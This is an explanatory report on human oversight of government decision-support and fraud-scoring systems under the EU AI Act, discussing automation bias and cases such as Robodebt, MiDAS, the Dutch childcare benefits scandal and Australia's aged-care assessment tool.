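# Human oversight of high-risk AI in government and parliaments, and the problem of automation bias

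## What human oversight and high-risk AI mean

Human oversight means that people supervise an artificial intelligence (AI) system while it is in use, and can understand, question, override and stop it. In a simple case, a system attaches a fraud score to a benefits claim and an official decides whether to stop the payment. The official can look into the claim, disagree with the score and pay the claimant anyway. Public bodies that use AI in decisions about people's rights often point to such an official as a safeguard, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk.

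Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) lends new claimants of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, an advance if they cannot wait for their first payment. In 2024–25 it made 1.4 million such advances, worth £0.8 billion, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* fairness assessment. A machine-learning model checks the requests for signs of fraud before the money goes out. Britain is outside the EU and the AI Act does not bind the department, but the official's position is much the same as in an EU country.

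### From records to a flag

From 2017 until early 2022, the city of Rotterdam used a model to pick out benefit recipients whose payments might no longer match their situation. The Municipality of Rotterdam's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, describes how the model worked. It used the city's records of each person's benefit amount, living situation, skills and chances on the labour market. It learned from the files of people the city had investigated in earlier years, for whom the city already knew whether the benefit had been lawful. It then gave each current recipient a score from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning a higher chance that the benefit was unlawful.

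A score of 0.8 is an estimate based on other people's files, and an official who reads it as "this person is a fraudster" has misread it. In Rotterdam, "unlawful" meant that the benefit did not match the recipient's actual situation, which can result from an honest mistake as easily as from a lie.

Someone has to decide which scores lead to action. According to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, DWP's model gives each claimant a risk score and flags those above a threshold for staff to review. Rotterdam decided each year how many people to interview and invited those with the highest scores, leaving out, for example, people it had recently checked. A recipient's chance of an interview therefore depended on everyone else's score as well as their own. Both systems are decision support, meaning that they give a score, recommendation or draft to a person who formally decides.

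A system that flags cases can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a case it wrongly flags, such as an honest claimant marked as a likely fraudster. A false negative is a fraudulent claim it fails to flag. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and that the system flags 65 claims, 15 of them fraudulent. The official opens 65 files, and in 50 of them, about three in four, the claimant has done nothing wrong. If the office raises the score needed for a flag, the system might flag only 25 claims, 10 of them fraudulent. False positives would then fall from 50 to 15, but false negatives would rise from 5 to 10. Unless the score is perfect, the office has to trade one kind of error against the other, and someone has chosen that trade-off before the official sees any files.

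What counts as an error also depends on what the designers built the system to predict. The Municipality of Amsterdam piloted a model called Smart Check from April to July 2023. The model used 15 data points to label applications for social assistance as "research-worthy" or not, and an employee then checked the label. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that examined the model, therefore counted a flag as a false positive if the application did not warrant investigation. By that measure, a flag can be correct even if nobody has committed fraud.

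The official sees only flagged claims, so the review can correct only false positives, where an honest claimant was flagged. Someone else has to look for the false negatives, which are fraudulent claims that were not flagged.

### Provider, deployer and the AI Act

Two organisations are often behind the score. In Rotterdam, the consulting firm Accenture built the algorithm and the city used it, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside the Suspicion Machine*. EU law calls a body a provider if it builds an AI system, or commissions one, and then markets it or brings it into use under its own name. The deployer is the body that uses the system under its authority, here the benefits office. A city that commissions a model and puts it into service under its own name is both. Both definitions mention public authorities, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the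 Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the law. The official is neither a provider nor a deployer, but is an overseer if the office assigns them the task of human oversight.

These terms come from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes as the world's first comprehensive legal framework on AI. The Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It bans a few practices and leaves most systems largely unregulated. It imposes strict duties, including human oversight, on high-risk uses, which are those that can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. These include some systems that decide who gets access to essential public services. A system's purpose therefore matters more than its technique. A learning method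 that is harmless in a spam filter can become subject to these duties when an agency uses it to judge benefit claims. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties.

The AI Act calls a system "high-risk" because of the harm its use could do to people, whereas DWP (2025) uses the term for requests that the model has identified as likely to be fraudulent. A system that is high-risk under the Act may well give most claimants a low risk score.

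### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Officials in two offices can have very different roles even when they use the same software. The ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI published by the European Commission list three arrangements for human oversight: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), a worldwide organisation of national parliaments, explains the same three in its guidance on AI for parliaments.

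With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. For example, a system may flag a claim, but the payment stops only if an official orders it. The IPU regards this as the highest level of human control, but not always feasible when a system has to work fast or handle large volumes.

With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. The benefits system would now stop the payment on every claim above the threshold, even if the official is away. The official would check a list of the day's stops and reverse the ones that look wrong.

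A human in command decides whether the office should have the system at all. The IPU includes the system's wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects in this role. datacraft's *Human oversight*, a guide for practitioners, adds the power to decide when and how to use the system. At the benefits office, this would be a task more for the head of the agency or the city council than for the official with the file. Rotterdam, for example, looked into an improved version of its model, found that it could not rule out the use of information related to nationality or origin, such as language skills, and stopped developing it.

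Researchers use the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) try to distinguish them by asking whether the decision would come about without the person. Someone whose approval is required is in the loop, even if they approve cases routinely, while someone who can only veto a decision is on the loop. An official who has two days to object before the system stops a payment is therefore on the loop, even if they read every file.

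An official can be in the loop for one consequence of a flag but not for another. DWP staff decide whether to refuse a flagged request for an advance, and the department calls this decision the "ultimate safeguard". But the BBC's *Universal Credit* article reported that payment stays on hold until staff have dealt with the referral. This delay seems to follow from the flag alone, and it affects people who asked for an advance because they could not wait. DWP says it also analyses the effect on how quickly legitimate requests are paid.

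Some agencies have automated decisions without any human oversight. Gilman, in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, describes MiDAS, which the US state of Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect unemployment insurance fraud. Over two years, with no human involvement, the system accused more than 40,000 people and demanded repayment with penalties of 400 per cent. An audit later found fault with 93 per cent of the accusations.

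Putting an official in front of such a system does not by itself produce oversight. Baum and Laux point out that someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but is not an overseer, because an overseer has to be prepared and well placed to notice a problem and step in. They also hold that oversight in the strict sense is always on the loop, because a person whom the process needs in order to run is part of the process. This definition is narrower than the IPU's usage, and narrower than most officials would recognise. But it points to a real difficulty at the benefits office, where the same official has to clear a queue of flagged claims and is also supposed to doubt the system that flagged them.

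### Overseeing a decision, a system or an institution

An official handling a case oversees one decision, such as whether to stop a claimant's payment, using whatever evidence the file, the claimant and the office's other records can supply. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, states in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that a person may override, suspend or disregard a system's output. Automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output even against other evidence, threatens this safeguard. By the reasoning in EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), an official who accepts a score mainly because the computer produced it has turned a human decision back into an automated one.

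Overseeing a running system requires looking at many cases together. If the model flags self-employed claimants far more often than their actual errors justify, a supervisor can detect this by comparing several thousand outcomes, but an official who sees only one such claimant cannot. The supervisor needs records of what the system produced and what staff did with it, along with the authority to halt the whole system, which the EDPS checklist calls "stop-the-line" authority. The checklist also recommends that auditors sample both positive and negative outcomes, which is one way to find fraudulent claims that the system didn't flag. Frequent overrides are also evidence of a problem. According to the EDPS, a system that needs constant human correction to work properly is badly designed and should not be used until it is fixed.

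Baum and Laux suggest that this second layer can partly make up for the front-line official's lack of distance, but it works with a delay. A supervisor who finds the pattern in March can change how the system treats claims in April, but a claimant who lost a payment in February still needs someone to go back to the file.

In the third kind of oversight, outside bodies scrutinize the institution that chose the system. When a claimant challenges a decision, courts examine whether the office acted lawfully. Auditors can act without a complaint. In 2021, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, Rotterdam paused its model after external auditors with government backing found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of the data risked producing biased results. Officials could not have fixed the first problem by reading files more carefully.

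Parliaments oversee institutions mostly by asking for information. Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2025) page records that a member of the British parliament asked in March 2025 when DWP would publish transparency records for the advances model, and that a minister replied a week later that the department was working to finalise them. The department's most senior official later wrote to MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through some 7,000 high-risk requests that staff had rejected. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* describes this disclosure as the first of its kind. To work out how often the model is wrong, MPs would also need to know how many flagged requests staff approved, and how many of the approvals and rejections were right.

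A parliament can also be a deployer. If its staff use AI, it needs people to check individual outputs and people to watch the system as a whole, as the benefits office does. The IPU advises parliaments to name in their AI policy the post or body with the authority to withdraw a system.

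## Why public decisions need a person who can overrule the system

The case for human oversight in government starts from people's dependence on a single agency. Someone refused a loan can try another bank, but a benefits claimant whose payment is stopped has no other agency to try, and neither does a prisoner who wants parole or a migrant who wants to stay in the country.

Administrative law, the body of rules on how public authorities make decisions, gives individuals some protection. The details vary between countries, but an authority generally has to consider the person's own case, hear them before deciding against them, give reasons, and accept that a court or another body may correct its decision. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which applies to the EU's own institutions, includes the right to be heard and the duty to give reasons. Article 47 guarantees an effective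 remedy in court.

None of this strictly requires a person, since an agency could collect the claimant's side through a web form and have software print the reasons. But a claimant may report something the form's designers did not foresee, such as receiving three months' wages at once. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, points out that a front-line official could soften a rule in such a case, whereas an agency can soften a coded rule only by redesigning the system.

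The argument also depends on systems making errors that an individual file can reveal, which they often do. If a fraud model flags a claimant because their income jumped in March, one payslip can show that the jump was back pay. Finding patterns across many cases remains the supervisor's job.

The last premise is that an official with authority will find the errors and correct them. A statute can give officials the power to do so, and researchers have since run experiments to test whether they use it, and use it well. If they don't, the claimant has little more than a right to have somebody look at the file.

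### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme replaced checks by staff with an arithmetical shortcut. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. Its overview, reproduced in the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes the earlier procedure. For years, the welfare department had compared the income that people declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. Where the gap was large and an overpayment likely, a compliance officer checked the file and contacted the person. If that did not explain the gap, the officer required the employer to supply more specific payment details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way.

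Under Robodebt the department set out to process 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. It wrote to people and told them to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the system averaged that figure over the period the employer had given, often the whole year, and treated the average as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose a student earns A$1,300 a fortnight for 10 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other 16 fortnights of the year, correctly declaring no income. The employer reports A$13,000, which the system spreads over 26 fortnights at A$500 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$300, the system calculates an overpayment of A$100 in each of the 16 fortnights and raises a debt of A$1,600. The student owes nothing, because Australian law based the benefit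 on what a person earned in each fortnight.

Payslips would have exposed the mistake, and under the old procedure an officer could have obtained the figures from the employer. Under the scheme, recipients had to provide this evidence themselves, for periods up to five years back. The department's website had told people, at least at the start of the scheme, that they needed to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

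The department had reason to expect that many people would not respond, because only about 40 per cent had made contact in its 2015 pilots. From September 2016 it still sent 20,000 notifications a week, about the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online process.

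*Accountability and justice*, which argued for a royal commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 and began cancelling debts in 2020. It had expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but the scheme cost about A$565 million, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023).

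The commission found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes it as saying that the automation, by "removing the human element", was "a key factor in the harm it did". Of the cases here, this is the strongest official support for the argument, but it does not show that more staff would have been enough. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version, in which officers handled the cases but followed an equally wrong rule, still raising debts from the same employer data when people did not respond.

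The department that set social security policy had also heard the objection before the scheme began, when its in-house lawyers advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. An officer handling one file could have corrected that debt, but only someone with power over the scheme could stop the rule itself. The people who had that power continued the scheme after newspapers reported many wrong debts in early 2017.

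### MiDAS

Michigan's state unemployment agency let a computer system, MiDAS, decide who had committed fraud. Gilman reports that an audit later faulted 93 per cent of the system's accusations. An official who checked ten of them at random could have expected to find about nine faulty ones. Fraud also depends on what a person knew and intended, and someone has to ask about that because a mismatch between two sets of records cannot establish it.

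MiDAS's errors would have been unusually easy for a reviewer to find, because 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong. If only 7 per cent had been wrong, the same reviewer could have read ten files, found no errors and reasonably concluded that the software worked. MiDAS is therefore much better evidence that files can reveal errors than that officials will find them under ordinary conditions.

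People eventually got a remedy through the courts. Dedyaev describes a 2017 settlement in *Zynda*, changes to state law the same year, and the Michigan Supreme Court's 2022 ruling in *Bauserman* that people could recover damages for violations of their constitutional rights. A court approved a US$20 million settlement in 2024, eleven years after the system started. In the meantime, on his reading of the documents, appeals had gone from formally available to practically out of reach, and the growth of the agency's penalty fund counted as a public achievement. Those two judgements, unlike the litigation dates, depend on one researcher's interpretation, because he coded the documents alone.

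A lawsuit can establish that an agency broke the law and compensate people, but it cannot undo the years in which the state treated them as fraudsters. An official inside the procedure can prevent that harm by cancelling a false accusation before it takes effect, which is the argument for having such an official as well as access to a court.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used an algorithm to help officials judge which applications carried a risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) report in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* that nationality was one of the features on which the algorithm based its predictions. Officials reviewed the files and made the decisions themselves, but those decisions still discriminated against minority groups.

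Amnesty International, which investigated the scandal in 2021, reported that the officials who reviewed applications flagged as high risk received no information about what had produced the risk score. An official in this position can check whether a family's paperwork is complete but cannot judge whether the file should have been flagged, because they cannot see that a foreign nationality contributed to the score.

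Careful checking may even make such a selection look better than it is. Suppose one family in ten has a receipt missing, whatever its nationality. If officials mostly open the files of foreign nationals, they will mostly find missing receipts among foreign nationals. Each finding is correct, and together they seem to confirm that the algorithm was right to pick those families, because nobody has opened the other files, where receipts are missing just as often.

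Officials also had little room to put things right. In December 2020, a committee of the Dutch parliament reported on how the tax authority had treated parents. For years the authority had demanded that parents repay a full year's benefit over small faults, such as being unable to prove that they had paid all of their own share of the childcare costs. The committee called the result an unprecedented injustice. It criticised not only the tax authority but also ministers, the administrative courts and parliament itself, which had passed the strict law. The government resigned in January 2021.

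The Dutch case had a person in the loop, with a file in front of them, and a formal decision, but these gave no protection. This weakens the simple version of the argument, that it is enough for a person to make the final decision.

### No reviewer, or a reviewer without the means

Michigan had nobody to review the accusations, so an agency in its position can improve matters by having an official examine each one before it takes effect. The Dutch tax authority had reviewers, but they lacked the information, and much of the legal discretion, to correct errors. Such an agency gains little from adding a second reviewer who sees the same score. It has to tell its staff why the system flagged a case and let them act on what they find. Robodebt mostly resembles Michigan, although its manual version in 2015 was closer to the Dutch arrangement.

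It can be hard to tell from outside whether oversight works, because an official signs the decision either way. In his coding of the American systems, Dedyaev gives absent and nominal oversight the same lowest score, and he looks at how often reviewers reject the system's recommendations to decide whether oversight is nominal. This is a sensible place to start, but the rejection rate is ambiguous without the system's error rate. Officials who reject 1 per cent of recommendations may be doing excellent work if 1 per cent are wrong, but if 20 per cent are wrong, they are approving cases without properly checking them.

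Dedyaev also cites researcher Ben Green's survey of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green found that such oversight often fails to give meaningful control, and that a reviewer may lend legitimacy to the output instead of correcting it.

Even a well-informed reviewer may come in too late. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026), an opinion essay, argues that many bad outcomes come from systems that work exactly as their designers intended. By the time an official sees a result, someone else has decided what the system should optimise and which data it should use. Robodebt fits this description well, since the averaging did what the department had designed it to do. Santoro concludes that governments should build limits into a system before they use it. That seems right, but designers will always overlook some cases, and limits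 set in advance do not help those claimants.

In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that Australia's reforms protect individual rights better and have some untested potential to address system-wide harms. But he finds that they do little about the structural reasons why governments build schemes like Robodebt.

### Australia's aged-care assessments

Since 1 November 2025, Australia has provided a clear example of a third arrangement, in which a qualified person examines the individual but has no legal power to change the result. When an older person asks for government-funded care at home, an assessor gathers information about their health, mobility and circumstances and enters it into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then assigns a level of funding and another assigns a place in the order of priority. *Aged care single assessment system*,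 a page from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), describes the tool that sets the funding level as a rules-based algorithm. The assessor faces the same difficulty whether or not such a tool would count as an AI system in the EU.

Under early guidance, assessors would be able to override the aged care assessment tool, according to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The government removed that power before the tool went live. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard officials had decided this in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget. Senator David Pocock asked the department what purpose the assessors then served.

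Liao counts 989 requests for review of the tool's decisions since November, against 170 in all of the 2024–25 financial year under the old system. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of them. It had affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while people had withdrawn 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. Of the 224 decisions the department affirmed or changed, it changed about 59 per cent. People who are content with a result rarely ask for a review, so this figure is not the tool's error rate. But it does show that a review can change many of the decisions people contest, and that these corrections come after the assessment instead of during it.

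Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* describes a complaint by a family whose mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months because of the tool's result. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly failed to register how urgent their cases were. An assessor who visits such a patient can see the urgency.

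The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal administration, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had run the system unreasonably and had not adequately explained how assessment answers lead to a result. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations that the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had made three years earlier. One was for a clear route to review, plain explanations and public access to the business rules and algorithms, and the other was for a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions.

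The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let the responsible officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases. According to Liao, that procedure lets assessors change the tool's inputs, but the algorithm still determines the funding. This seems a poor substitute for an override. An assessor who thinks a result is wrong may be tempted to adjust the answers until the tool produces a better one, which would leave the agency with inaccurate records and no trace of the disagreement. If officials could override the result and record that they had done so, the department could at least see where its tool goes wrong.

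The investigation did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or how often people received wrong ones, which limits what the case can prove. The department cited 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 completed assessments that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. A Senate committee has since also recommended changing the law to allow an override, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

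### Officials also err and discriminate

The Australian department said it standardised because money for aged care is limited and a standard method distributes it consistently and fairly. Two assessors may judge the same frail person differently, and under a fixed budget every generous assessment leaves less for someone else. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes the promise of such programmes as replacing fallible human judgement with "something more consistent, efficient and fair".

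Human judgement can be prejudiced, which is a worse fault than inconsistency. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc review research indicating that officials look for cues that fit their stereotypes, or respond to such cues without noticing. In the United States, supporters of predictive policing presented it as a race-neutral answer to discriminatory policing. If an agency lets biased officials overrule an algorithm, they may do so only to help applicants they sympathise with.

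Officials can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, and nothing in administrative law guarantees that their overrides will reduce the total number of errors. Suppose a system gets 50 of every 1,000 decisions wrong. If officials correct 30 of these errors but spoil 10 decisions that were right, the total falls to 30. If they correct only 20 and spoil 40, it rises to 70, and claimants as a group would have been better off without the overrides.

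Officials and systems spread their errors differently. A prejudiced official does harm in the cases they handle, and a colleague or an appeal body may notice. A mistake in a coded rule recurs in every case the rule covers, which is how Robodebt reached 99,404 people within months. The scheme was consistent but unfair, because it applied the same averaging to people with steady wages and people with irregular ones, and the irregular earners ended up with false debts.

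An agency can also control how officials use overrides by requiring written reasons, comparing overrides across groups of claimants and letting people appeal. These measures don't remove prejudice, but they leave evidence that someone can examine. Apart from accuracy, claimants have an interest in putting their case to somebody who can act on it, even if the decision then goes against them. The older person in the Australian example doesn't have that opportunity, because the assessor who listens to them cannot act on what they hear.

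The reply is weakest where the official and the system tend to make the same mistakes. Many models learn from officials' past decisions, so they can pick up the officials' prejudices. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc add that a recommendation that matches an official's bias can look like mathematical proof of it, giving the official a seemingly legitimate reason to discriminate. An official who already suspects foreign families and sees a high risk score for one has little reason to look further. An override protects that family only if the official is willing to doubt a score that confirms their suspicion.

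## Which government systems count as high-risk

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. If a system that an agency uses to score claimants is not classified as high-risk, national law and the agency's own judgement determine whether a person oversees it.

A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU product laws in Annex I and needs an assessment by an outside body, as some medical devices do. Under Article 6(2), it is high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas. High-risk systems that help governments make decisions about people mostly fall under Annex III.

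The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) go through Annex III use by use, with examples. The Commission published them for comment in May, after missing the 2 February deadline set by Article 6(5). They show how the Commission reads the Act, but they are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret it authoritatively. The final guidelines may also differ from the draft.

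### From software to a listed use

The first step in classification is to decide whether the software is an AI system. The definition in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act requires a system to make inferences, so a program that only follows steps written by people may not qualify, however much harm it can do.

The next step is to identify the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission considers that a provider that presents a tool as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, has in effect included them. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the sales brochure promotes the tool to welfare offices for deciding claims. An agency that sets up a general chatbot to assess benefit claims can also make it high-risk, and may take on the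 provider's duties under Article 25.

A system is high-risk if its intended purpose matches a use in Annex III, unless the provider can rely on an exemption in Article 6(3), which the Commission calls the "filter".

### The public uses in Annex III

Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or contractors acting on their behalf, use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission counts healthcare, social security, social housing and childcare among these benefits and services. A system that only evaluates eligibility is covered even if an official makes the award, and so is one that ranks eligible people for a limited number of home-care hours. Tax remission is not covered, because the Commission does not regard it as a benefit or a service. Point 5(d) separately covers systems that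 sort emergency calls or triage emergency patients.

Point 6 lists five uses in law enforcement. Police, prosecutors, probation services and prisons might use AI to assess who is at risk of becoming a victim of crime, detect lies, evaluate the reliability of evidence, assess who might offend or reoffend, or profile people during an investigation. Point 6 does not cover a map that predicts where burglaries will happen, because the map does not assess a person.

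Point 6 also leaves out the administrative work of tax and customs authorities. A model that picks individual taxpayers for an ordinary audit therefore seems to fall outside it, even if it profiles them, while a similar model that picks benefit recipients falls under point 5(a). The Dutch tax authority's childcare benefits algorithm would have been on the list, but a model the authority used to select tax returns probably would not, even though either could lead to a family facing a demand for money.

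For migration, asylum and border control, point 7 covers lie detectors, assessments of the risk that a traveller or migrant poses, help with examining applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, and systems that identify people, apart from checks of travel documents. Here too, it matters whether the system singles out individuals. The list includes a system that picks particular passengers on a flight for a medical test, but not one that an authority uses to decide whether everyone on the flight should be tested.

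In the administration of justice, point 8(a) covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. A tool that estimates for a criminal court how likely a defendant is to reoffend also comes under point 6, because the European Commission treats courts acting in criminal matters as law enforcement authorities for this purpose.

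Listing a use as high-risk does not make it lawful, so a police force or border authority still needs a basis in other EU or national law for the system it wants to use.

### Why adding an official does not change the class

According to the European Commission's draft, a system can be high-risk even if it only advises the officials who take the decisions. Only the intended purpose determines whether a use is on the list, and having a person in the procedure does not change that purpose. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot cite that oversight as the reason a system is not high-risk.

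Exempting a system from the high-risk category because an official signs each decision would defeat the purpose of the Act. The agency would then have no duty under the Act to make sure that the official understands the system or can overrule it. The Dutch officials who reviewed childcare benefit files lacked that understanding, because they did not know what had produced the risk score.

The Commission also gives automation bias as a reason for classifying systems as high-risk. It includes lie detectors at borders even when an officer makes the final decision, because the officer may rely too much on the output.

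When the Commission considers changing Annex III, Article 7 requires it to take into account whether a person can override the system, how far people depend on the outcome, how much power the authority has over them and how easily a mistake can be reversed. These factors resemble the concerns behind administrative law, but a provider cannot use them to argue that its own system should come off the annex.

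### The filter in Article 6(3)

The filter takes a listed system out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned pages into searchable text or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by making the wording of a decision clearer. It may not put forward a materially different result.
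- It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. An agency could use such a tool to find offices that refuse unusually many claims.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by giving the official the relevant legal provisions. A recommendation on the case itself goes too far.

A system has to meet only one of the conditions to qualify for the exception, and the European Commission's view is that no separate assessment of whether the system is dangerous is allowed. The Commission reads the conditions narrowly because the filter is an exception to rules that protect, among other things, fundamental rights. It also treats several connected components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a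 tool into parts that look harmless.

The filter never exempts a listed system that profiles people. Profiling, a term the Act borrows from data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, economic situation, reliability or likely behaviour. Grouping applicants by age is not necessarily profiling, but using their age and nationality to predict which of them will overstay a visa is. This holds even if the prediction rests on statistics about earlier travellers, because the system applies those statistics to an individual.

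This absolute rule seems to exist because the four conditions describe work that leaves the judgement about a person to somebody else, whereas a profile already contains such a judgement. The person can also be a member of staff. For example, a tool that looks for deviations in recruitment decisions loses the exemption if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. But profiling alone does not put a system on the list, so the rule does not help the taxpayer in the audit example.

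The provider decides whether the filter applies, so a city that develops its own model is the first to judge whether that model needs the safeguards. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. National market surveillance authorities can check the classification, demand corrections and penalise providers that misclassify a system to avoid the rules.

### A benefit-fraud score

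The European Commission gives an example very close to the models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam. A system checks benefit applications for irregularities or signs of fraud and flags some of them, and a case handler then assesses whether the flagged claims are fraudulent. The Commission classifies the system as high-risk because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal.

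A city probably can't avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that its model only suggests which files deserve a closer look, as Amsterdam's did with the label "research-worthy". In the Commission's healthcare example, a system assesses whether an outside body should examine an application in depth, and it is high-risk even though a case handler decides whether to forward the file. Point 5(a) also covers revoking and reclaiming benefits, so it can apply to a model like Rotterdam's, which scored people who already received them.

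The filter does not exempt a fraud score either, because the score uses personal data to predict how a person has behaved or will behave. Annex III's exception for detecting financial fraud applies only to point 5(b), on creditworthiness. The fraud score is the clearest of the four cases here.

### A tool that sorts incoming letters

If a benefits office uses AI to sort its post into "medical evidence", "change of address" and "appeal", the provider can rely on the filter, because Recital 53 of the Act gives classifying incoming documents as an example of a narrow procedural task. If the tool only works out which team should deal with an application, the European Commission places it outside point 5(a), and the provider does not even have to register it.

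A sorting tool can become high-risk if it also evaluates what it sorts. In the Commission's example about visa files, a tool may sort documents into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates without being high-risk, but not label documents "useful" or "less useful". If the benefits office used its tool to move claimants who seem to be in hardship to the top of the pile, the tool would be high-risk because it would be setting priorities by evaluating people. It would probably also be high-risk if the office fed the sorted categories into its fraud score.

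An exempt tool can still do harm if, for example, it files an appeal under "change of address" and the claimant misses a deadline without anyone having judged the appeal. The exemption rests on the assumption that such errors do not affect the substance of decisions, which is plausible for most letters but not for an appeal.

### A chatbot that summarises asylum files

This is the hardest of the four cases to classify. Point 7(c) covers systems that assist an authority in examining asylum applications, and the European Commission counts early steps such as analysing interviews and documents as part of that examination. Whether a listed system is high-risk then depends on whether its summary only prepares the official's assessment or already influences it.

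In the Commission's examples from the benefits field, a system that summarises medical reports for a case handler can avoid high-risk classification under the filter if it does nothing more and the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A chatbot that answers factual questions, such as how old the applicant is, can avoid it too. But a chatbot that answers legal questions about a particular person's claim is high-risk, because its answers materially influence the decision.

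In asylum cases, the Commission regards a system as high-risk if it uses the substance of a live case to highlight inconsistencies, prioritise issues, challenge evidence or recommend next steps. A chatbot may therefore be exempt when an official asks it to summarise an interview, but it is helping to assess credibility if the official then asks where the applicant's account contradicts an earlier statement. If a single assistant performs both functions and steers the examination, the Commission assesses it as a whole, so the provider cannot classify the functions separately. A chatbot that rates an applicant's credibility would probably also be profiling.

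Even a plain summary has to leave things out. If an applicant mentions two arrests and the summary includes only one, an official who later finds the second in the file may think the applicant made it up. In the medical example, the case handler must review the reports, which prevents this problem. But people use summaries to avoid that reading, and the more they trust the tool, the less of the file they are likely to read. The Commission relies here on the same kind of human checking that it refuses to accept as a reason for taking a fraud score off the list. Unlike the score, the summary contains no verdict on the applicant, but this difference matters less than the opposite classifications suggest.

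### An income-averaging formula

Australia's Robodebt scheme divided a person's income evenly over a period and raised debts from the result. An agency in the EU that did the same might not be using an AI system as the AI Act defines it, because a person has specified the arithmetic and the system doesn't infer how to produce its output. Recital 12 of the Act excludes systems that automatically carry out operations under rules defined solely by people, and the European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system falls within the Act.

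The line is less clear for more elaborate rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law of July 2026, adds a list of AI technologies for the bodies that assess products, and the list includes expert and knowledge-based systems. Software that infers a conclusion from a large set of hand-written rules may therefore count as AI, though software that only divides an annual income by 26 almost certainly does not.

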